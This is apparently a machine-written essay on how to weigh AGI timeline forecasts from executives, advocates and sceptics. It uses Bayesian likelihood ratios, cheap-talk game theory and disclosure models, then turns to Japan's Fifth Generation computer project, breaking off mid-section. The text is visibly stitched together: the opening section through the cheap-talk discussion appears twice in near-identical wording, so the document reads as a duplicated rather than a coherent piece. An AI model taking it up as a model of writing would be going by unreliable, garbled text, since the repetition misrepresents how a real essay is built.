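# AGI Forecasts by Interested Parties: How to Weigh Them and Whether They Should Shift Policy

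## What a timeline forecast is, who has an interest in it, and how to update on it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive or economically valuable work. A timeline forecast is a claim about when AI will reach a stated level of capability, given as a date, a range of dates, or a probability of reaching that level by a certain year. Many of the best-known AGI forecasts come from interested parties, meaning people whose wealth, funding, power, standing or political aims are helped or hurt by what others believe about the forecast. They include campaigners, researchers and professional sceptics as well as the heads of AI companies.

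When someone with a stake in AGI says that it is near, a listener has to decide how far to update, and a government or funder has to decide whether its policy should depend on anyone's date. A listener can have good reason to update even when the policy should stay the same. If a policy is worth adopting whenever the probability of near-term AGI is above 5%, a forecast that raises the listener's estimate from 20% to 50% doesn't affect the decision.

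Definitions of AGI differ enough to make forecasts hard to compare. Some people require a system to do all or almost all cognitive tasks as well as a person. Others count only work that somebody would pay for, or only work that a person can do at a computer, which excludes robotics. Still others require discoveries at the level of the best scientists. A system could pass for a well-educated adult in an hour-long conversation and still fail at a month of ordinary employment, so two forecasters who name 2030 and 2045 may disagree only about what "AGI" means. A forecast also needs resolution criteria, which are conditions set in advance for judging it right or wrong. Many public forecasts have none. The phrase "thousands of days", for example, covers everything from under six years to about twenty-five.

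### Who gains from which date

A company that raises money to build AGI needs investors to think AGI will arrive within the life of their investment. Its leaders and staff usually hold equity, and it competes for researchers who could easily work somewhere else. Some critics say a company with heavy losses needs the forecast to survive, so its chief executive would call AGI close regardless of their private beliefs. A large, profitable firm has less at stake, although its share price could still fall if its leaders announced that AGI wasn't coming.

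Regulation can give executives reasons both to say AGI is near and to play that down. An executive who describes AGI as near and dangerous may help bring about licensing rules that an established firm can afford and a newcomer can't. Describing it as near and strategically decisive may win subsidies or faster permits for power plants. But lawmakers who believe AGI is near may also write rules the company would oppose, so the same executive has a reason to sound more relaxed before a legislative committee than at an investor meeting.

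Advocates have interests as well. An organisation that campaigns on the risks of AI finds donors and recruits more easily if the danger looks close, and someone who has spent five years preparing for AGI would find it painful to conclude that it is fifty years off. Sceptics may have a book or newsletter whose premise is that the industry oversells its products. Some run research programmes or start-ups built on a rival approach, which look better when the dominant approach does badly. Campaigners against AI's present-day harms compete for attention and some of the same grants with those who warn of future harms.

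People with a stake in AGI forecasts also tend to know more about the subject. Employees of a leading AI company have seen its unreleased models and know which experiments failed. Outsiders with no financial stake often lack this information, so a listener who consults only them may miss relevant evidence.

### Lying, bias and selection

Three processes can make an interested party's forecast too short (or, for a sceptic, too long). The speaker may lie, naming a date they don't believe. They may sincerely believe a date they reached through wishful or motivated reasoning, giving each encouraging result a little too much weight. Or they may have reasoned no worse than anyone else, but hold their job because of what they believe.

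This last process, selection, is easy to overlook because nobody in it does anything wrong. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 researchers in a field expect AGI within five years. A company founded to build AGI hires 50 people, all from that hundred, since nobody else finds the mission plausible. A journalist who visits the company will find that everyone expects AGI within five years, although no one has lied and the salary hasn't changed anyone's mind. The informative figure is the one in ten across the field, and the agreement among the employees adds nothing to it. Selection also occurs when a publisher wants a book on why AI is overrated and looks for an author who already thinks so.

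The distinction matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Talking to staff off the record helps against lying but probably does little against sincere bias or selection. A forecast that someone wrote down before joining a company is free of any bias from the job, but selection still explains why that person is there to be asked. Only choosing people without regard to their opinions deals with selection. A listener deciding how much to discount a forecast doesn't always need to know which process is at work, because all of them raise the chance that the speaker would say "soon" even if AGI is not coming soon.

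### Discounting a witness without dismissing the claim

Rejecting a claim because of its source is usually called the genetic fallacy. Whether AGI arrives by 2030 doesn't depend on who owns shares in AI companies. If an executive argues that computing power has grown at a certain rate, that performance has risen with it, and that the growth can continue for four more years, a listener can examine the premises and the inference. The listener would have to do the same if the argument came from someone with no financial stake.

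When an executive offers only testimony, such as "I expect AGI in three years", the listener can judge it only by what the executive knows and what he or she would have said if the truth were otherwise. The executive's stake in the forecast is directly relevant to that judgment. It is therefore a legitimate reason to discount a bare prediction, but not to dismiss an argument. In practice executives mix the two, so a listener has to separate them.

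In online arguments about AGI, one side compares asking AI companies for forecasts to asking the car industry how fast cars will be in five years, which it considers reasonable. It agrees that nobody should ask a tobacco company whether smoking is safe, but says that predicting what a product will be able to do is different from judging its harm. The other side replies that the car industry also has reasons to exaggerate its future, because governments partly base research subsidies and transport plans on their expectations of the industry. A middle position is to consider the industry's forecasts without deferring to them, and to give more weight to what its engineers say privately than to what its chief executives say.

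How much weight a carmaker's forecast deserves depends on what it predicts. Top speed has risen in small steps and many outsiders can measure it, so a company that promises an implausible figure will look foolish within a couple of model years. A forecast of when cars will drive themselves anywhere in any weather is harder to check, because nobody has crossed that threshold and there is no agreed test for crossing it. An AGI date is more like the self-driving forecast, while a forecast of next year's score on an existing AI test is closer to the top-speed forecast.

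### How far a statement should move a listener

The middle answer can be made exact with Bayes' rule, which in its odds form reads:

odds after the statement = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the speaker would make the statement if the claim is true, divided by the probability that they would make it if the claim is false. If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and the statement should not change anyone's confidence in the claim.

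The numbers in this example are invented. A listener thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is coming soon, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. A chief executive would say "soon" 95% of the time if that were true and 80% of the time if it were false. Hearing the chief executive say it therefore multiplies the listener's odds by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, which raises them to about 0.30 and the probability to about 23%. A disinterested expert would say "soon" 70% of the time if it were true, because the expert is less likely to notice that AGI is near, and 20% of the time if it were false, because the expert is much less inclined to announce it when it isn't.

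| Speaker and statement | Chance of it if AGI is soon | Chance of it if AGI is not soon | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive: "soon" | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 23% |
| Executive: "not soon" | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 6% |
| Expert: "soon" | 70% | 20% | 3.5 | 47% |
| Expert: "not soon" | 30% | 80% | 0.38 | 9% |

The results in the executive's rows depend almost entirely on the 80%, the assumed chance that an executive would say "soon" even if AGI were distant. Someone who thinks company leaders would always say "soon" puts 100% in both columns, and the listener's estimate stays at 20%. Someone who thinks leaders would say it in only half of the cases where AGI is distant replaces the 80% with 50%, and the same statement then raises the listener's estimate to about 32%. People who ignore executives and people who listen to them seem to disagree mainly about this number,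 which neither side can measure directly.

There is also a limit to how far a forecast should be discounted. Some listeners become more doubtful that AGI is near when they hear an executive say it is coming soon. That would be right only if executives were more likely to say so when it was false than when it was true. This could happen if, for instance, a company whose progress had stalled made larger promises to keep its funding. But showing that it does happen takes a separate argument, beyond the fact that executives have a stake in the answer.

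An executive who says "not soon" moves the listener further than an expert who says the same thing. Lawyers have long treated a statement that damages the speaker's own interests as more credible than a self-serving one. The table shows why: a speaker with every reason to say "soon" who says the opposite probably has evidence for it. But it can be hard to tell what the speaker's interest was at the time. An executive who plays down expectations a week before a product launch may be trying to make the product look better by comparison. A warning that one's own product could be dangerous seems to go against the speaker's interest, but it also advertises how powerful the product is.

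A costly signal is an action that would be too expensive for someone who didn't believe the claim it supports. In the standard example from economics, which Michael Spence developed in the 1970s, an able worker proves her ability by getting an education that a less able worker would find too burdensome. For AGI, the obvious candidate is spending on data centres. This signal is weaker than it looks, because AI may be a profitable business even without AGI, and some of the money belongs to outside investors. The investors' willingness to pay is also some evidence, to the extent that they understood what they were buying.

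Personal bets are cleaner evidence of what a forecaster believes, but someone who expects catastrophe or enormous abundance soon after AGI has little use for winnings that arrive afterwards. Their refusal to bet is therefore weaker evidence that they doubt their own forecast than it seems. A sceptic can partly solve this by paying the forecaster first and collecting the money back, with interest, if AGI fails to arrive by the agreed date.

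Several executives who agree are hardly independent witnesses. They watch the same test results, answer to similar investors, hire each other's staff and read each other's interviews. If three of them were independent, a listener who started at 20% could apply the ratio of 1.19 three times and arrive at about 30%. If the second and third only repeat the first, the right answer is still 23%. Making the same mistake with experts leads to a larger error. Three independent experts would take the listener from 20% to about 91%, while three who all rely on one influential paper would take the listener only to 47%.

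People don't seem to make this correction naturally. In a doctoral thesis chapter written with Li Song, Mayskaya (2017) reports an experiment in which participants passed information around a circle of only four people. They appeared not to allow for the possibility that they had already heard the information that reached them. The researchers consider part of this failure reasonable, because each participant also had to account for other people's mistakes. AGI forecasts travel through a much larger network that nobody has mapped.

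### When talk is cheap

The invented percentages are for a speaker whose habits are fixed, but real speakers adapt. If investors start adding three years to every date a founder gives them, the founder can start giving dates three years earlier. Economists study this problem as "cheap talk", meaning statements that the speaker loses nothing by making and that nobody can check at the time.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, use the example of a job applicant, Sally, and an employer that wants to put able people in a demanding job and others in an easy one. If Sally would be miserable in a job that doesn't suit her, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe what she says about her ability. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better, the employer learns nothing from her claim. In the interesting case, she wants to seem somewhat more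 able than she is, but not so much that she gets work she can't do.

Farrell and Rabin argue that Sally's talk can still be informative there because her words don't have to carry a precise meaning. If they did, she could inflate her claim to offset any discount the employer applied, and her talk would be worthless. But if the employer distinguishes only a few broad grades, she can't exaggerate by a little. She would have to claim a whole grade higher, which may be further than she wants to go.

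*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) generalizes this. Under standard assumptions, the speaker in effect divides the range of possible truths into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), written for MIT students, sets out the usual textbook case, which has simple numbers. In a version applied to AGI, the truth *t* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, where 0 means AGI is very distant and 1 means it is almost here. The speaker knows *t* and sends a message to the listener, who then chooses an action *a*, such as how heavily to invest. The listener wants *a* to equal *t*, while the speaker wants it to equal *t* + *b*, where *b* is a bias known to both. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between *a* and their own target.

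Say there are two messages, "far" when *t* is below some cut *c*, and "near" when it is above. A listener who knows only the interval does best to pick its midpoint, so "far" leads to the action *c*/2 and "near" to (1 + *c*)/2. A speaker who sits exactly at the cut must find the two actions equally good, or the cut would be somewhere else. The speaker's target there, *c* + *b*, must therefore fall halfway between them:

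*c* + *b* = (1 + 2*c*)/4, which gives *c* = 1/2 − 2*b*

At a bias of 0.1 the cut comes at 0.3, so "far" means the bottom 30% of the range and "near" means the rest. A third message isn't possible. In Wolitzky's version of the condition, each interval is longer than the one below it by 4*b*, here 0.4. The second and third intervals would therefore exceed the first by 0.4 and 0.8, and those differences alone add up to more than the whole range. In general, *N* messages are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1, so three messages need a bias below 1/12. Dean (2017) derives this condition in slightly different form in the lecture slides *Cheap Talk*. At a bias of 0.25 the lower interval shrinks to nothing, and at that bias or above the speaker conveys no information.

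Below that point, coarse talk is still informative. At a bias of 0.1, the two messages remove 63% of the variance in the listener's initial beliefs, and at 0.2 they remove 27%. "Far" also moves the listener more than "near" does. The listener would choose 0.5 before hearing anything, and at a bias of 0.1, "near" raises that choice to 0.65 while "far" lowers it to 0.15. As in the table of invented percentages, the listener learns little when a speaker who leans towards "soon" says it, and much more when that speaker doesn't.

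There is always another equilibrium, in which the speaker's words carry no information and the listener ignores them. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so game theory can't rule it out. Farrell and Rabin think this outcome is absurd when the two sides share a language and have some common interest. They argue that people start from the ordinary meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it, which is roughly the right way to read an interview with a founder.

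AGI companies do have a partial common interest with their listeners. A company that promises AGI in two years will have to raise more money in year three from people who remember the promise, and it may lose staff who took it seriously. Like Sally, it has reason to limit its exaggeration. But that reason is weak if the company's leaders can sell shares long before anyone can judge the forecast, and it disappears if the speaker wants the same response whatever the truth is. Wolitzky gives this last case as one of the situations in which every equilibrium is uninformative, at least when the listener faces a single yes-or-no choice.

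Two of the model's assumptions fit AGI forecasts badly. Crawford and Sobel's speaker knows the truth, but no executive knows when AGI will arrive. An executive has at most some private evidence, so even a perfectly honest forecast would leave a listener with a lot of doubt. The model's listener also knows the exact size of the speaker's bias, which nobody knows for a real company leader. I think both differences are reasons to update less than the model's intervals suggest.

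## What a timeline forecast is, who has an interest in it, and how to update on it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive or economically valuable work. A timeline forecast is a claim about when AI will reach a stated level of capability. It can be a date, a range of dates, or a probability that AI will reach that level by a certain year. Many of the best-known AGI forecasts come from interested parties, meaning people whose finances, power, standing or political aims are affected by whether others believe the forecast. These include campaigners, researchers and professional sceptics as well as the heads of AI companies.

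How far should a listener's own view move when someone with a stake says that AGI is near? And should a government or a funder let a decision depend on anybody's date at all? A forecast can change the listener's view without changing the decision. If a policy is worth adopting at any probability above 5%, it should be adopted whether the probability is 20% or 50%.

Definitions of AGI differ enough to make forecasts hard to compare. Some people require a system to do all or almost all cognitive tasks as well as a person. Some count only work that somebody would pay for, and some count only work that a person can do at a computer, which excludes robotics. Others mean a system that makes discoveries at the level of the best scientists. A system could pass for a well-educated adult in an hour of conversation and still fail at a month of ordinary employment, so two forecasters who name 2030 and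 2045 may disagree only about the definition. A forecast also needs resolution criteria, which are conditions set in advance for judging it right or wrong, but many public forecasts have none. The phrase "thousands of days", for example, could mean anything from under six years to about twenty-five.

### Who gains from which date

A company that raises money to build AGI needs investors to think that AGI will arrive within the life of their investment. Its leaders and staff usually hold equity, and it has to compete for researchers. Some critics say that a company with heavy losses needs the forecast to survive, so its chief executive would call AGI close regardless of what they privately believed. A large, profitable firm has less at stake, although its share price could still fall if its leaders announced that AGI wasn't coming.

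Government policy can give AI executives reasons both to play up and to play down a near date for AGI. An executive who describes AGI as near and dangerous may help bring about licensing rules that established firms can afford and newcomers can't. One who describes it as near and strategically decisive may win subsidies or faster permits for power plants. But lawmakers who believe in a near date may also write rules that would hurt the company, which gives the same executive a reason to sound more relaxed with lawmakers than with investors.

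Advocates also have interests. An organisation that campaigns on the risks of AI finds donors and recruits more easily if the danger looks close, and someone who has spent five years preparing for AGI would find it painful to conclude that it is fifty years off. Sceptics may have a book or newsletter premised on the claim that the industry oversells its products. Some run research programmes or start-ups built on a rival approach, which look better when the dominant approach does badly. Campaigners on the present-day harms of AI compete with those who warn of future ones for attention and some of the same grants.

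People with a stake in a timeline forecast also tend to know more about the subject. Employees of a leading AI company have seen models that it hasn't released, and they know which experiments failed. A listener who tries to avoid bias by consulting only people with no financial stake will often miss this information.

### Lying, bias and selection

An interested party's forecast can be too short, or too long if the party is a sceptic, because the speaker is lying about what they believe. The speaker may also sincerely believe a date reached through motivated reasoning, by giving each encouraging result a little too much weight. Or the bias may come from selection, where the speaker has reasoned no worse than anyone else but holds the job because of the belief.

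Selection is easy to overlook because nobody involved does anything wrong. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 researchers in a field expect AGI within five years. A company that sets out to build AGI hires 50 people, all from that hundred, since nobody else finds the mission plausible. A journalist who visits the company will find complete agreement that AGI will arrive within five years, though no one has lied or been swayed by a salary. That agreement adds no evidence beyond the fact that one in ten researchers across the field holds this view. The same thing happens when a publisher wants a book on why AI is overrated and looks for an author who already thinks so.

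Distinguishing between lying, sincere bias and selection matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Talking to staff off the record helps against lying but probably does little against sincere bias or selection. A forecast written before someone joined a company is free of bias caused by the job, but selection may still explain why that person works there. Only a sample chosen without regard to people's opinions deals with selection. A listener deciding how much to discount a forecast doesn't always need to know the cause, because all three raise the chance that an AI executive would say "soon" even if AGI is not coming soon.

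### Discounting a witness without dismissing the claim

Rejecting a claim because of its source is the genetic fallacy. Whether AGI arrives by 2030 doesn't depend on whether the forecaster owns shares in an AI company. If an executive argues that computing power has grown at a certain rate, that performance has followed it, and that the growth can continue for four more years, a listener can examine the premises and the inference, as they would have to if the speaker had no financial interest.

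Testimony differs from argument because it gives the listener no reasoning to examine. When an executive simply says "I expect AGI in three years", the listener can only consider what the speaker knows and what he or she would have said if the truth were otherwise. The speaker's stake bears directly on that, so it is a legitimate reason to discount the bare prediction, but not to dismiss an argument. In practice executives mix the two, and a listener has to separate them.

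In online arguments about AGI, some people compare AI companies to carmakers. They say it is reasonable to ask the car industry how fast cars will be in five years. They agree that nobody should ask a tobacco company whether smoking is safe, but say that asking about a product's harms is different from asking what it will be able to do. Others reply that carmakers also have reasons to exaggerate their future, because expectations about cars influence government research subsidies and transport planning. A middle position is to give the industry's forecasts some weight without deferring to them, and to trust its engineers, speaking privately, over its chief executives.

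How much to trust a carmaker's forecast depends largely on what it predicts. Top speed has risen in small steps and outsiders can measure it, so a company that promises an implausible figure will look foolish within a few years. A forecast of when cars will drive themselves anywhere in any weather concerns a threshold that nobody has crossed and that has no agreed test. An AGI date resembles the self-driving forecast, while a forecast of next year's score on an existing test is closer to the one about top speed.

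### How far a statement should move a listener

Bayes' rule makes the middle answer exact. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the statement = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the speaker would make the statement if the claim is true, divided by the probability that they would make it if the claim is false. A statement that the speaker is equally likely to make in both cases has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate of whether the claim is true.

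The numbers in this example are invented. A listener gives AGI "soon" a probability of 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. A chief executive would say "soon" in 95% of the worlds where that is true and in 80% of the worlds where it is false. Hearing the executive say it multiplies the listener's odds by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, which raises them to about 0.30 and the probability to about 23%. A disinterested expert is less sure to notice that AGI is near and much less inclined to announce it when it isn't, and would say "soon" in 70% of the worlds where it is true and in 20% of the worlds where it is false. Hearing the expert say it would multiply the original odds by 3.5 and raise the probability to about 47%.

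| Speaker and statement | Chance of it if AGI is soon | Chance of it if AGI is not soon | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive: "soon" | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 23% |
| Executive: "not soon" | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 6% |
| Expert: "soon" | 70% | 20% | 3.5 | 47% |
| Expert: "not soon" | 30% | 80% | 0.38 | 9% |

The result in the executive's rows depends almost entirely on the 80%, the chance that an executive would say "soon" even if AGI were distant. If company leaders would always say "soon", both columns become 100% and the listener's estimate stays at 20%. If they would stay silent in half of the worlds where AGI is distant, the 80% becomes 50% and the same statement raises the estimate to about 32%. People who ignore executives and people who listen to them seem to disagree mainly about this number, which neither side can measure directly.

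Discounting a forecast can, at most, reduce its weight to zero. Yet some listeners become more doubtful that AGI is near when an executive says it is. That would be right only if executives were more likely to say so when it was false than when it was true. This could happen if, for instance, a company whose progress had stalled made larger promises to keep its funding, but showing that it does happen requires evidence beyond the executive's stake in the answer.

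An executive who says AGI is not coming soon should shift a listener's estimate more than an expert who says the same thing. Lawyers have long treated a statement against interest, one that damages the person who makes it, as more credible than a self-serving one. As the table shows, a speaker who has every reason to say "soon" but says the opposite has probably seen evidence for that view. But it is hard to know what the speaker's interest was at the time. An executive who plays down expectations a week before a product launch may be trying to make them easier to exceed. A warning that one's own product could be dangerous seems to go against the speaker's interest, but it also advertises how powerful the product is.

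A costly signal is an action that wouldn't be worth taking for someone who didn't believe the claim it supports. In the standard example from economics, developed by Michael Spence in the 1970s, an able worker proves her ability by getting an education that a less able worker would find too burdensome. For AGI, the obvious candidate is spending on data centres. It is a weaker signal than it looks, because the spending may also pay off if AI becomes a good business without reaching AGI, and some of the money belongs to outside investors. Their willingness to invest is also some evidence, at least to the extent that they understood what they were buying.

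Personal bets are clearer evidence of what people believe. But someone who expects catastrophe or enormous abundance soon after AGI has little use for money that arrives afterwards, so refusing to bet is only weak evidence that they doubt their forecast. A sceptic can partly solve this problem by paying them up front and being repaid with interest if AGI doesn't arrive by the agreed date.

Executives who agree with each other are hardly independent witnesses, because they watch the same test results, answer to similar investors, hire each other's staff and read each other's interviews. If three of them were independent, a listener could apply the ratio of 1.19 three times and would arrive at about 30%. If the second and third only repeat what the first has said, the listener should stay at 23%. Wrongly treating experts as independent leads to a larger error. Three independent experts would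 take the listener from 20% to about 91%, while three who all rely on one influential paper would take the listener only to 47%.

People don't seem to make this correction naturally. In a doctoral thesis chapter written with Li Song, Mayskaya (2017) reports an experiment on a network of four people arranged in a circle. Participants appeared not to allow for the possibility that the information they received was repeated. The researchers attribute part of this failure to a rational cause, which is that each participant also had to account for others' departures from the best strategy. AGI forecasts travel through a much larger network that nobody has mapped.

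### When talk is cheap

The invented percentages apply only if the speaker's habits stay fixed, but real speakers adapt. If investors start adding three years to every date a founder gives them, the founder can start giving dates three years earlier. Economists study this problem as "cheap talk", meaning statements that carry no direct penalty for the speaker and that nobody can check at the time.

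*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a job applicant, Sally, and an employer that wants to put able people in a demanding job and others in an easy one. If Sally would be miserable in a job that doesn't suit her, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe what she says about her ability. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better, the employer can learn nothing from what she says. In the interesting case, she wants to seem somewhat abler than she is, but not so able that she gets work she can't do.

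Sally's talk can still be informative there, even though she can inflate her claim to offset any discount the employer applies. Farrell and Rabin point out that her words need not have a precise meaning. If the employer distinguishes only a few broad grades, she can't exaggerate by a little. She has to claim a whole grade higher, which may be further than she wants to go.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, generalized this by showing that, under standard assumptions, the speaker in effect divides the range of possible truths into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, sets out the usual textbook case for MIT students, and its numbers are simple enough to apply to AGI here. Suppose the truth *t* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0, meaning AGI is very distant, and 1, meaning it is almost here.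 The speaker knows *t*. The listener hears a message and chooses an action *a*, such as how heavily to invest. The listener wants *a* to equal *t*, but the speaker wants it to equal *t* + *b*, where *b* is a bias known to both. Each loses the square of the distance between *a* and their own target.

Say there are two messages, "far" when *t* is below some cut *c*, and "near" when it is above. A listener who knows only the interval does best to pick its midpoint, so "far" leads to the action *c*/2 and "near" to (1 + *c*)/2. A speaker who sits exactly at the cut must find the two actions equally good, or the cut would be somewhere else. The speaker's target there, *c* + *b*, must therefore fall halfway between them:

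*c* + *b* = (1 + 2*c*)/4, which gives *c* = 1/2 − 2*b*

At a bias of 0.1 the cut comes at 0.3, so "far" means the bottom 30% of the range and "near" means the rest. A third message isn't possible. In Wolitzky's version of the condition, each interval must be longer than the one below it by 4*b*, which is 0.4 here. The second and third intervals would therefore exceed the first by 0.4 and 0.8, and the three together would be longer than the whole range. In general, *N* messages are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1, so three messages require a bias below 1/12. Dean (2017) derives this condition in slightly different form in the lecture slides *Cheap Talk*. At a bias of 0.25 the lower interval shrinks to nothing, and at that bias or above the speaker conveys no information.

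Coarse talk is still informative below that point. At a bias of 0.1, the two messages remove 63% of the listener's initial uncertainty, measured as variance, and at 0.2 they remove 27%. "Far" is the more informative message. The listener would choose 0.5 before hearing anything, and at a bias of 0.1, "near" raises that choice to 0.65 while "far" lowers it to 0.15. The invented percentages showed the same pattern, in which the listener learns little when a speaker who leans towards "soon" says it, and much more when that speaker doesn't.

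There is always another equilibrium, in which the speaker's statements carry no information and the listener ignores them. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so the theory by itself can't rule it out. Farrell and Rabin think this outcome is absurd when the two sides share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. They argue that people start from the ordinary meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it, which is roughly the right way to approach an interview with a founder.

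Companies that forecast AGI do share some interests with their listeners. A company that promises AGI in two years may have to raise more money in year three from people who remember the promise, and it may lose staff who took it seriously. Like Sally, its leaders have reason to limit their exaggeration. That reason is weak if they can sell shares long before anyone can judge the forecast. It disappears for a speaker who wants the listener to say yes whatever the truth is, which Wolitzky gives as a case where every equilibrium is uninformative.

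Even a speaker like that may be believable when making comparisons. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller profits equally from either sale, so the buyer can believe a claim that one is better, though not a claim that both are excellent. The honest hint raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, an executive's view that AI will master software before laboratory work may deserve more trust than the same executive's date for AGI, provided the company sells both equally well. Wolitzky warns that such equilibria may be fragile, because even a small preference for one answer could determine what the speaker says.

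A forecaster's honesty can also depend on who is listening. *Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey of theory and experiments by Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), describes a model by Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons in which one speaker faces two listeners. Sometimes the speaker would lie to each listener in private but can be honest with both in public, and sometimes the presence of one listener prevents honesty that was possible with the other. An executive whose forecast of AGI "soon" attracts investors but alarms regulators has less to gain from exaggerating to both at once than from telling each a different story. It is therefore worth comparing what a company tells each group separately.

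Two of Crawford and Sobel's assumptions fit AGI forecasts badly. In their model, the speaker knows the truth, but no executive knows when AGI will arrive. An executive has at best some private evidence, so even a perfectly honest forecast would leave a listener with a lot of doubt. The model's listener also knows the exact size of the speaker's bias, which nobody knows about a real company leader. But people in laboratory games tend to be more honest than the theory predicts, and Blume and colleagues call this over-communication a persistent theme of the experiments. The stakes in those games are tiny compared with those of a funding round, so how far the finding carries over is unknown.

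### When listeners can check

Cheap talk is one extreme. At the other, listeners can verify whatever a speaker says, so the speaker can stay silent but cannot lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats the two as ends of a continuum, and statements about AI fall all along it. A date for AGI given on a podcast is near the cheap talk end, while a score on a public test that outsiders can rerun is near the verifiable end.

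A suspicious listener can learn a lot from a biased speaker if the speaker's claims can be checked. Suppose a company has given its model an exam marked from 0 to 10 and can either publish the mark or keep quiet. The listener knows that the exam took place and that the company wants to look good. A company with a 10 will publish. Silence then implies a mark of 9 at most, so a company with a 9 will publish too, to avoid being thought to have a lower mark. The same reasoning applies to each mark down to 0, so the listener can work out the mark even if no rival or regulator is involved.

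Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when a decision-maker needs competition among interested parties to get at the truth. If the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and the parties' interests, competition may be unnecessary, as in the exam. If the decision-maker is naive or badly informed, competition is not always enough. It can replace knowledge and sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the decision-maker aims to advance the parties' own welfare. In other settings, only competition and scepticism together are enough. As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the central condition, all the information comes out if some party wants the truth known, whatever it is.

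AGI forecasts meet these conditions only in part. Listeners often don't know which tests a company has run, so they can't conclude anything definite from its silence about a particular one. Rival AI companies compete mostly over whose model is better. Their interests largely coincide on whether AGI is near, so hearing from a fourth company adds little to hearing from three. Sceptics have the opposed interest but usually lack the evidence, since the results that would best support them may be failed experiments inside the companies. Milgrom and Roberts's opposed parties help the audience only if the one who wants a fact known can also show it. Sceptics can do that with public models, because a critic who finds an embarrassing failure can publish it for anyone to reproduce.

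A company can also steer a listener with results that are all true. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who may choose which investigation to conduct but must report its full outcome to a judge who knows how it was designed. The judge starts with a 30% probability of guilt and would acquit without further evidence. Suppose the prosecutor designs an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is then guilty with a probability of 50%, so a judge who convicts at even odds convicts 60 people, although only 30 are guilty.

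An AI company that picks its own evaluations is in a similar position, and it has the added advantage that its audience seldom knows which ones it rejected. Publishing the numbers is therefore a good defense against the charge of lying, but a poor one against the charge of bias. The company loses this power to select when outsiders choose the tests and commit to them before seeing any results.

Most AGI forecasts combine claims that can be checked with claims that can't. A sceptical listener can check what today's systems can do, what they cost and how fast they have improved, even when the speakers are biased. Getting from there to a date takes judgement, so the listener has to rely on the likelihood ratio and ask what this person would have said whatever the evidence. A forecast with a deadline and resolution criteria is less like cheap talk because anyone can score it later, even though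 nobody can check it on the day it appears. That should make forecasters more careful if they expect to still need an audience by then.

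## The Fifth Generation computer project and the public money it moved

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began a ten-year project to build "fifth-generation" computers. Engineers classified the first four generations by their parts, from vacuum tubes to microprocessors, but MITI wanted the fifth to have new abilities. It would reason from stored knowledge and handle human language well enough to translate it. That is less than AGI, a term nobody used at the time, but it was a forecast about AI with a deadline, which passed more than thirty years ago. Many of the people who repeated the forecast abroad had something to gain by doing so.

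### What Japan promised and what it built

MITI and the big Japanese computer companies set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to carry out the Fifth Generation project. Its researchers chose logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and rules and the computer answers a question by deducing the answer from them. For example, if a program contains the facts that Aiko is Ben's parent and Ben is Chie's parent, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can deduce that Aiko is Chie's grandparent.

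Each step in such a proof is one logical inference. A typical workstation of the time performed about 100,000 inferences a second, and ICOT wanted a prototype that performed between 100 million and a billion. It planned to reach that speed with "parallel inference machines", in which many processors would work on the same problem at once. The schedule allowed three years for initial research, four for building subsystems and three for a complete prototype.

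By the time the work wound down in 1994, the project had spent a little under ¥57 billion, or about $320 million. For comparison, IBM alone spent $1.5 billion on research and development in 1982. ICOT had produced five working parallel inference machines, a programming language for them called KL1, and some applications, including a theorem prover and a system for legal reasoning. Hardly anyone outside the project wanted the machines, and they didn't make computers that reason common.

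One reason was that ordinary processors improved much faster than the planners had expected, so commercial workstations soon outran the special hardware. The programming language, KL1, was another problem. When several rules might apply, a logic program normally tries one and goes back to the others if it fails. That is hard to coordinate across many processors, so KL1 committed to one rule as soon as a preliminary test succeeded and discarded the alternatives. This made parallel programs practical, but a program could miss an answer that followed from its own rules, which weakened the case for using logic.

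A MITI committee later credited the project with major contributions to computing, though the committee had an obvious interest in justifying the expense. More plausibly, ICOT trained a generation of Japanese researchers and advanced the theory of parallel programming. Its bet on parallel hardware also looks better now than in 1992. Chipmakers ran into limits on processor speed in the 2000s and turned to multiple processors, and today's AI depends on massively parallel chips. Those chips run neural networks, however, which were not part of ICOT's plan.

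### How the alarm reached Congress

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, was a pioneer of expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. In 1983 he and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*. McCarthy (1983), in a draft of *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck*, identified the book's two main claims as that "knowledge engineering" would dominate computing by the 1990s and that America was in deep trouble unless it organised a systematic effort to compete with Japan.

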